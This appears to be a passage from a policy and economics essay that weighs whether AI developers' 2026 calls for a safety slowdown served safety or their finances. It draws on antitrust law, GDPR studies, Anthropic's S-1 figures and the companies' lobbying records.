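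Chinese developers would lose most from it. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites a Hugging Face report that their models accounted for 41% of downloads from the site. American companies that build products on these models would lose a cheap supplier. The same article reports that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed restrictions when they heard the government was considering them. It would also hurt American developers that publish weights, including OpenAI and Google, which have published some smaller models.

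Amodei's June essay does not propose a separate limit on open-weight models, but the Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* treats the government power he proposes to block releases as a restriction on open source. The article has a point, because Amodei also wants the government to be able to reverse a release, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An agency would have to be stricter with an open-weight model before release and assume that some users would remove its safeguards. This is a good safety reason for treating such models differently, but doing so would also help companies that compete with them. In August Amodei said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks.

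Amodei also wants the US to tighten export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment sold to China. This raises competitors' costs more directly than any testing rule. Anthropic loses almost no revenue because it doesn't sell chips, but Nvidia loses sales. American developers may find chips easier to buy. Amodei's stated reason for the controls is military, and he compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

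### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on whether such rules favour large companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, counting the outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers when serving EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

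The researchers measured concentration with an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If two companies have 50% each, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. If the split changes to 70% and 30%, the index rises to 5,800, which is 16% higher. The increase they found was therefore substantial, and it came largely from Google and Facebook. But the overall increase had faded by the end of 2018. It lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

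*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, with similar results. All the suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share.

The law seems to have had a larger effect on phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the long-run loss of new apps would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third. This estimate leaves out what people gained in privacy.

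The evidence on apps is a poor guide to a law like SB 53, because the GDPR applied to companies of almost any size, including people who made an app in their spare time. A law that covers perhaps a dozen developers can't cause nearly as large a loss. The behaviour of the websites is more relevant, as they preferred large suppliers partly because they could be held partly responsible for a supplier's mistakes. Business customers may treat AI developers the same way. A bank may well prefer a model that passed a government test to one that was exempt. In that case, an exemption would lose a small developer the bank's business, even though it saved the cost of testing.

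The GDPR also shows that a rule can favour large companies that did not ask for it. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the law while the EU was drafting it, but Google still gained market share. An increase in concentration after a rule takes effect is therefore not evidence of capture.

AI laws are too new for this kind of study to show much about them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's main duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

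### A slowdown as an agreement not to compete

Critics also object to the slowdown call on grounds that would apply even without a government rule. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. Each company's existing model keeps its value longer if nobody releases a better one, and each company saves on training.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American law treats such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, regardless of the reasons for them. Courts could easily see a pact to stop developing or releasing models as an agreement of this kind.

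The antitrust risk depends on how developers arrange the slowdown. A company that decides to pause by itself has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. Felstead thinks developers could defend this scheme more easily than a direct pact if each signed a separate contract with a common auditor. One company's failed test could still restrict another's products. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

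Developers could not count on safety as a defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and could owe three times the damage it had caused if it lost.

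Authorities have also punished agreements to slow technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the technology that AI developers propose to hold back may endanger it. But a court that refused to consider safety would not take this difference into account.

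Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) writes that governments would only have to permit the talks. The request later became broader, or at least more companies made it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Constantin adds that the EU couldn't grant such a waiver because it stopped approving individual agreements in 2004.

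Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

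It is less clear what the alleged agreement restricted. On 16 September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody had named an upcoming model that would be delayed. Public statements of agreement are also weaker evidence of a pact than an exchange of release dates would be. Anthropic's training delay in November was a bigger step, but the company announced it as its own decision.

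Companies take less legal risk when they ask Congress to slow everyone down. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, so competitors may jointly lobby even for a law that restricts competition. Felstead adds that developers would plainly not be conspiring if they obeyed a statute that required them to stop at a certain level of capability. The law Amodei outlined in November would therefore need much less of an antitrust exemption than the coordination he proposed in September.

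Many antitrust experts doubt that the companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to create a special exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, including letters stating in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One panellist warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption could cover test results and security warnings without allowing companies to agree on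 when to release models.

An agreement among a few developers to slow down might not last long. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) compares the idea to the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production, and notes that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to join. If Meta and the Chinese developers kept going, the companies that slowed down would lose customers to them. A developer that wanted a slowdown, whether to profit from it or to prevent a catastrophe, would therefore need a government to impose it on the others.

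### The charge of capture and the replies

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came almost a year before the call for a slowdown. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in an essay that people should treat advanced AI as a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

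Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic supported exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 did, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The argument about customers works for start-ups that build products on Claude, since Anthropic loses sales if they fail, but not for start-ups that train competing models. Anthropic would gain customers if a rule discouraged those competitors and left buyers with fewer models to choose from.

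Amodei and Sacks resumed the argument in August 2026. Kahn reports that Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Sacks called a new AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval. Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that chains can probably follow more easily. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier AI company, so safety rules might still reduce competition in AI, for example by leaving three frontier developers instead of five.

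Critics of the September call objected particularly to the combination of new rules and an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion companies asking for both want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also suggests how companies could hold safety talks.

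Chinese state media made much the same charge. Global Times quoted Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing research institute, who said the leaders wanted to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers. Another researcher, Liu Dian, said that established companies could afford testing and audits while later entrants would struggle to. The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese developers, and Sacks is a venture capitalist, a profession that profits when start-ups face few rules. Their reasoning about fixed costs is still correct for a rule without an exemption.

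An exemption answers much of that complaint. Protection from small companies also can't be worth much to Anthropic, because its main competitors are OpenAI and Google, which can afford any test that Anthropic can. The competitors that a rule might weaken are mid-sized developers and the Chinese companies that make cheap open-weight models. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more plausible for limits on open weights and chip exports than for a testing law with a generous threshold.

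Defenders of the companies also note that regulation has hurt those who asked for it. In June, the month Amodei proposed giving the government power over releases, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Kahn reports. A company that only wanted protection from competitors might have become more cautious about asking for such power, yet Amodei asked for more regulation in November. But the administration had acted without the law he proposed, and Anthropic could reasonably prefer a law that limits officials' discretion to having no law.

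The speed limit in the November plan would affect competition differently depending on who had to obey it. If every developer had to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, a company six months ahead would stay about six months ahead. If only the most capable models triggered the wait, competitors could catch up while the leader waited. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone who cared only about safety might have to promise the same thing, because no leading company would join a slowdown that made it lose its position, though his critics could call the promise an admission of self-interest. Safety is a reason to slow any company that approaches a dangerous level of capability, but hardly any reason to slow one that is still far below it.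 If Anthropic lobbied to limit companies far below that level too, that would be better evidence for the capture charge than anything in the September essay.

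## Training costs, share sales and the fear of a crash

A joint slowdown could make the leading AI companies richer even if it hurt none of their competitors, because each would spend less on training. Critics of the September call suspect that the companies wanted this saving, or at least a respectable reason to spend less, while they were raising money from investors. Anthropic has since published its accounts and reporters have obtained many of OpenAI's figures, so readers can now check part of this argument.

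### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). It also had a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), but nearly all of this came from notes that investors could convert into shares. When Anthropic's value rose, the notes gained value too, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid nobody.

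Without that charge and some others, including the cost of paying staff in shares, Anthropic made a profit of $1.62 billion. It also took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. In the second quarter, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At the end of 2025, its computing costs had exceeded its revenue. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

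OpenAI is losing far more money. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $21 billion is the gap between revenue and spending. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used audited accounts to put the total loss at about $38.5 billion, which must include other charges.

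OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expected revenue of about $35 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* comparison of operating losses in the latest quarter, counting pay in shares as a cost, in which OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion and Anthropic $567 million.

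None of these figures separates training from the cost of serving customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Serving has probably taken a larger share since then because sales have grown so much.

### Slowing together and slowing alone

Suppose several similar companies each take in $40 billion a year and spend $18 billion on serving customers and $25 billion on training, so each loses $3 billion. If all of them cut training to $15 billion and keep their customers, each makes a profit of $7 billion. If only one makes the cut, customers may leave it for better models. If its revenue and serving costs both fall by half, it loses $4 billion.

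| $ billion | Revenue | Serving | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 40 | 18 | 25 | −3 |
| Everyone slows down | 40 | 18 | 15 | +7 |
| One company slows down alone | 20 | 9 | 15 | −4 |

A company that cared only about money would therefore want a joint slowdown but would rather race than slow down alone. It would also want the agreement enforced. If one company kept training at the old rate while the others slowed down, and its revenue and serving costs rose by half, it would make $8 billion, $1 billion more than if it had kept to the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July, six weeks before Amodei's essay.

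A company that cared about safety would want much the same thing. Suppose AI has a 4% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. If every company slows down, the chance falls to 2%, which prevents $20 billion of expected harm. If one company slows down alone, the others keep building dangerous models and the chance falls only to 3.9%. That prevents $1 billion of expected harm and costs the company $1 billion in profit, so even a company that valued other people's losses as highly as its own would have no clear reason to slow down alone. If its managers believed they were more careful than their competitors, they might even think slowing down alone would make a disaster more likely.

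Anthropic's preference for joint slowing therefore doesn't reveal its motive. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause by itself if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, points out that the company raised $30 billion in the same month. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Either motive could have led him to this conclusion. In Mowshowitz's similar reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but wants the rest of its pacing plan to apply to the whole industry.

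The example also depends on how many customers would leave. With these costs, a company that slows down alone improves its result for the year as long as it loses less than about 45% of its revenue. A developer that badly needed cash could cut training without waiting for others to do the same, if it expected to keep most of its customers. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November was a small step of this kind, though nobody outside the company knows what it cost or saved.

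### The case that money drove the call

Two days after Amodei's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* argued, according to 정, that saving on training costs would matter most to a company about to sell shares. In Semafor's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model might not be the best sales pitch.

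In *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who wrote in *Computerworld* that a slowdown could help OpenAI "save cash on R&D" and that the big American companies might hope it would stop lesser rivals from catching up.

Another version concerns what the companies tell investors. In *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, an article for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, 张 describes the call to slow down as a way to manage expectations before a share sale and leave room for later spending cuts. Investors would much rather hear that a company is slowing down for safety than that it has run out of money. According to Slashdot, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, similarly suspected that the warnings worked as hype before the share sales and might hide growth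 that was already slowing.

Anthropic's growth had slowed. The S-1 figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, which more than doubled to $11.6 billion in the second and grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI. Amodei published his essay near the end of the third quarter, so he presumably knew roughly how it was going. But 45% growth in three months is fast enough that Anthropic had little need of an excuse.

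The timing of the listing is also suggestive, since Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, more than three months before the September essay. The shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), while Dina gives a total of more than $100 billion. Employees also had money at stake, since they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

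Critics disagree about what Anthropic gained from this timing. The warnings should have made investors more optimistic about its growth if they worked as hype, but less optimistic if they prepared investors for lower spending and slower progress. A company might attempt both, with different investors in mind, but evidence for one explanation counts against the other.

OpenAI's postponement of its own listing is easier to explain by money. Its valuation was already a concern in June, and it has had trouble raising money since. Dina reports that by December it was still trying to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to list below that valuation unless enthusiasm for AI recovered quickly. The delay also leaves OpenAI without the proceeds of a share sale,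 which would be very useful to a company that uses up $45 billion a year. Altman's safety reason for the delay may have been sincere, but his bankers would have recommended a delay anyway.

### What a slowdown would cost the same companies

The main objection to the money explanation is that investors pay for growth. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A 1% fall in that valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion. That is more than the $10 billion a company saves on training in the example, although the company would save that amount every year.

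Deirdre Bosa, a CNBC reporter whom 张 quotes, thinks a slowdown would directly undermine the valuations because they depend on continued progress at the frontier, especially with open-weight models close behind. She argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped improving their models for a year, customers could find a nearly equivalent one for much less. Bosa also thinks a listed company would find it very hard to tell investors that it needs to slow down, so she sees OpenAI's delayed listing as following naturally from what Altman had been saying about commercial pressure.

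The S-1 supports Bosa's point. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its competitors if this approach failed. Amodei wants a speed limit on this same process, but a limit on Anthropic alone would threaten the plan it had just presented to investors.

Anthropic would also save less on training than the example suggests. The S-1 lists seven contracts for computing power and equipment worth $630 billion in total, and Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of that, or 70%. Anthropic would still owe this money if it stopped training, so a slowdown would help its finances only if it could use the spare capacity to serve paying customers.

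Anthropic had already made most of these commitments by early autumn. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 September that the company had $518 billion in computing commitments, most of which it could not cancel.

Contracts like these may give a company more reason to speed up. If Anthropic paid the $441 billion in equal amounts over six years, it would pay $73.5 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It therefore needs much higher sales. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that customers can reduce their use of Claude fairly quickly, while Anthropic must pay some suppliers a minimum amount regardless of demand. Anthropic also warned that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements.

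OpenAI doesn't appear to expect to save money soon. Its spending accelerated in the second half of 2026, after Altman had begun to talk about slowing down. Dina reports that it forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027 and expects to use another $40 billion of cash, which implies spending of about $145 billion, up from about $80 billion. Some of the increase will pay for serving more customers, which could continue during a slowdown in development. But if OpenAI's managers had supported the call to slow down mainly to save money, they would probably have told investors to expect lower costs.

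OpenAI needed relief most, but Anthropic wrote the plan. By the middle of the year Anthropic was generating cash and had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to Mowshowitz, its founders also keep a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. That makes it hard for new shareholders to force them to raise profits. The savings explanation therefore fits Altman's quick agreement better than it fits Amodei's essay.

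### How share prices reacted

Investors' reactions offer another test of the money explanation. If a slowdown would make AI companies more profitable, their share prices should rise when a slowdown becomes more likely.

Amodei published the essay on a Saturday, when stock exchanges were closed. 张 reports that assets linked to OpenAI fell by 7% and assets linked to Anthropic by 2.8% on Hyperliquid, an online platform open around the clock. One well-known technology investor predicted that AI shares would open more than 10% lower on Monday, but prices around the world fell only slightly.

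Share prices may fall only slightly even when investors expect a slowdown to do serious damage, because they may also think it unlikely. If they thought a slowdown would reduce a company's value by 30% but had only a 10% chance of happening, the price should fall by about 3%. The direction of the movement is more informative than its size, and it suggests that traders did not see the call for a slowdown as good for profits.

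This evidence is weak. Few people trade such assets on a weekend, so a handful of nervous sellers can move the price. News of OpenAI's postponed listing broke the same day (Huo, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, NPR, 2026), which may explain why its assets fell further. Traders may also have reacted to Amodei's warning about a dangerous swarm of agents, which would be bad for the industry whether or not anyone slowed down. Even a perfect measure of traders' expectations would not show what Amodei expected.

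Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price, although American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares also rose in early trading on the news of its training delay. But the company had listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, well below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully reported in October, and by early December it was worth about $1.4 trillion. The slowdown call did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares, though it may have lowered the price.

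### Nvidia and the sellers of computing power

Nvidia's position is much easier to predict from its financial interests than Anthropic's is. If four developers each cut training spending by $10 billion, they would buy $40 billion less computing power. By Tully's figures, chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost of a data centre, so a lasting cut would sharply reduce orders for Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia would have no saving to offset the loss.

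Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the San Francisco conference in September that no new rules were necessary. According to Slashdot, he advised AI companies to hold back products until they knew the products were safe. This would suit Nvidia, because a developer that delays a release has already bought or rented the chips to train the model, and it is the developer that loses revenue during the wait. Under Amodei's plan, Nvidia would bear more of the cost.

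Huang may also sincerely believe that faster progress is good for the world. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so he stood to gain if a slowdown did raise that company's value. But chip sales matter far more to Nvidia than this investment.

Microsoft, like Nvidia, earns more when developers race, but it also owns a large part of OpenAI and trains its own models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed wider testing by outsiders in an internal memo that September and wrote that companies must take the time to make the technology safe. Testing does not necessarily reduce how much computing developers rent, so Nadella's position put less of Microsoft's revenue at risk than support for a limit on training would have.

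### Two ways AI could cause a crash

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published the best-known account of how AI could cause a crash by ruining other businesses, a fictional memo set in June 2028. In the story, companies use AI to write software they used to buy, so software firms lose their customers. AI agents then find consumers the cheapest way to order food, pay for things or sell a house, and middlemen lose their fees. Employers replace office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. These workers take worse jobs and spend less, which hurts other businesses. Loans that depended on the workers' pay or on software firms' revenue go bad. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and American shares fall 38% from their peak.

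The memo worried investors, and Bloomberg partly blamed it for a fall in the stock market. Several critics found the story implausible. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that delivery apps provide a service that an AI agent couldn't simply bypass. The journalist Timothy Lee pointed out that the property company Redfin had already tried to undercut estate agents and failed, partly because buyers want a person to show them around. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the memo hadn't shown why losses in some industries would bring down the whole financial system.

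There is also an economic objection to the memo. If AI does $100 of work for $10, either the employer keeps the other $90 or customers pay lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain the $90 spend less of it than the workers would have. This could happen for a while, since company owners tend to save more of their income than office workers do, but governments could tax some of the gains and central banks could cut interest rates. The memo is therefore more useful as a description of how losses might spread than as a forecast.

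Financial authorities have mostly warned that AI companies may not earn enough to pay for their data centres. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched. Two months later it reported estimates that the industry might spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years and raise about half of it from outside, mostly by borrowing. Debt makes a crash more dangerous because lenders lose money too, and may then stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI.

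The two shocks would give AI companies different reasons to approach the government. In Citrini's story, AI companies sell more than ever, at least for a time, and their main worry would be angry voters, which support for displaced workers could help address. If AI companies couldn't pay their own bills, they would want cheaper loans, public money or an agreed cut in spending. Only this second shock could lead to a financial rescue, and Anthropic's accounts give little sign that the company needed one in September.

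### OpenAI's requests for public support

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer's financial needs shaping its policy requests. On 27 October 2025 it wrote to the White House asking the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electricity grid equipment. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees to help American manufacturers expand. It gave competition with China as the reason.

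The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so the data centre's owner might receive the credit and pass on only part of it through lower rent. Either way, taxpayers would pay for some of OpenAI's expansion.

Nine days later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, and used the word "backstop". Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. If a guarantee cut the rate on $50 billion of debt from 10% to 5%, the borrower would save $2.5 billion a year. The government might never pay anything, but it would bear a large loss if the borrower failed. A guarantee would be especially valuable to OpenAI, which, as Dina notes, has no credit rating from the major agencies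 and so must pay more to borrow.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours and said the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres. He acknowledged the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which would help OpenAI indirectly by increasing the supply of chips.

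OpenAI wanted help to build faster even though it was losing money and had promised to spend enormous sums. Anyone who argues that the same financial pressure led it to support a slowdown ten months later has to explain why its response changed. Investors may have become less willing to fund the expansion, as OpenAI's difficulties with its latest funding round suggest. But the break-in at Hugging Face also happened during those ten months, and it would have given Altman a reason to change his mind even if OpenAI had been profitable.

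### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, so the company's lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The inclusion of a risk is therefore little evidence of how much the executives worry about it. But investors can also sue over false statements, so the prospectus's account of the company's plans and contracts is more reliable than most of what its executives say in public.

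Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe the risks to its business. Mills reports that Meta's risk section was less than a quarter as long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that a serious accident involving any frontier model, even a competitor's, could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Anthropic also warned that opposition to data centres could bring new charges or restrictions.

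The first of these warnings gives Anthropic a financial reason to want safety rules for its competitors, even if the rules don't keep them out of the market. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Anthropic and everyone else would benefit in the same way if outside evaluators prevented a disaster at OpenAI.

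Anthropic mentions job displacement too, but mainly as something that could harm the company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing counts the possible costs to shareholders but leaves out the harm to everyone else. He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about the risks to the public. His complaint is partly about the purpose of a prospectus, because the law requires the company to warn investors, not the workers its products may replace. Still, the warning confirms that Anthropic sees displacement as a financial matter, which is a premise of the argument about public anger.

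In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company also told investors that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the share sale led Anthropic to tone down its warnings of catastrophe in the document that mattered most to buyers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses them to sell shares.

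Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI's risks could be used against it in court. If Claude contributed to a disaster, a plaintiff could quote Amodei's essays to show that the company knew of the danger. His warnings may still attract customers and investors, but they could also cost the company a lot of money in court.

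## Lobbying and election spending compared with public statements

AI companies' actions on particular bills are better evidence of what they want than their executives' public statements about policy. Most of those statements carry no penalty, although Amodei's warnings could one day hurt Anthropic in court. A company that writes to a governor about a bill has to take a side on its actual text, and lobbying and contributions to campaign committees cost money.

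### Positions on five measures

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the much milder SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

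New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the fines and made it similar to California's SB 53.

Federal preemption would override state AI laws, with or without a federal law to replace them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

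In the table, the profit row gives the position for a company that wants lower costs and less liability, and the safety row gives the position for a company that expects the rule to work. A measure is a diverging case when the two positions differ.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit predicts** | Oppose | Unclear | Oppose as passed; unclear as signed | Support | Weaken it |
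| **Safety predicts** | Support | Support | Support | Oppose, unless federal rules are as strong | Keep it strict |
| **Diverging case?** | Yes | No | Yes, as passed | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes (July 2024), then mildly favourable (August 2024) | Supported (September 2025) | Criticised it as passed (June 2025); backed it as signed (December 2025) | Opposed (June 2025, February 2026) | No reported lobbying against it; signed the code (July 2025) |
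| OpenAI | Opposed (August 2024) | Opposed (August 2025) | Backed it as signed (December 2025) | Supported (March 2025) | Lobbied to weaken it (2022); signed the code (July 2025) |
| Google | Opposed unless amended (2024) | Its trade groups opposed (2025) | Its trade groups opposed (2025) | Supported (March 2025) | Lobbied to weaken it (by 2023); signed the code (July 2025) |
| Meta | Raised concerns (2024) | Called it a step in the right direction once it had passed (September 2025) | Its trade groups opposed (2025) | Supported (March 2025) | Lobbied to weaken it (by 2023); refused to sign the code (July 2025) |
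| Microsoft | Its trade groups opposed (2024) | Its trade groups opposed (2025) | Its trade groups opposed (2025) | Its lobbyists supported it (June 2025) | Lobbied to weaken it (by 2023); signed the code (2025) |

A company's position on SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives because the bill put so little burden on large developers. A company that cared only about profit might have supported it to look responsible, or opposed it to discourage other states from passing stricter laws. Signing the EU code is also weak evidence, since the law binds a developer whether or not it signs.

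Where profit and safety predict different positions, OpenAI, Google and Meta either took the one that profit predicts or took none. That does not prove they ignored safety. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and someone who cares about safety can reasonably prefer one good national law to fifty uneven state laws. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws in return for a voluntary partnership, which is much weaker than the licensing Altman had requested two years earlier.

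Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked California to remove from the bill some of the state's power to act before a disaster had happened. After the legislature made several of the changes it requested, Anthropic wrote to the governor that "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain and stopped short of endorsing the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill more clearly. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised the stricter version of the RAISE Act partly because he thought it could hurt smaller companies.

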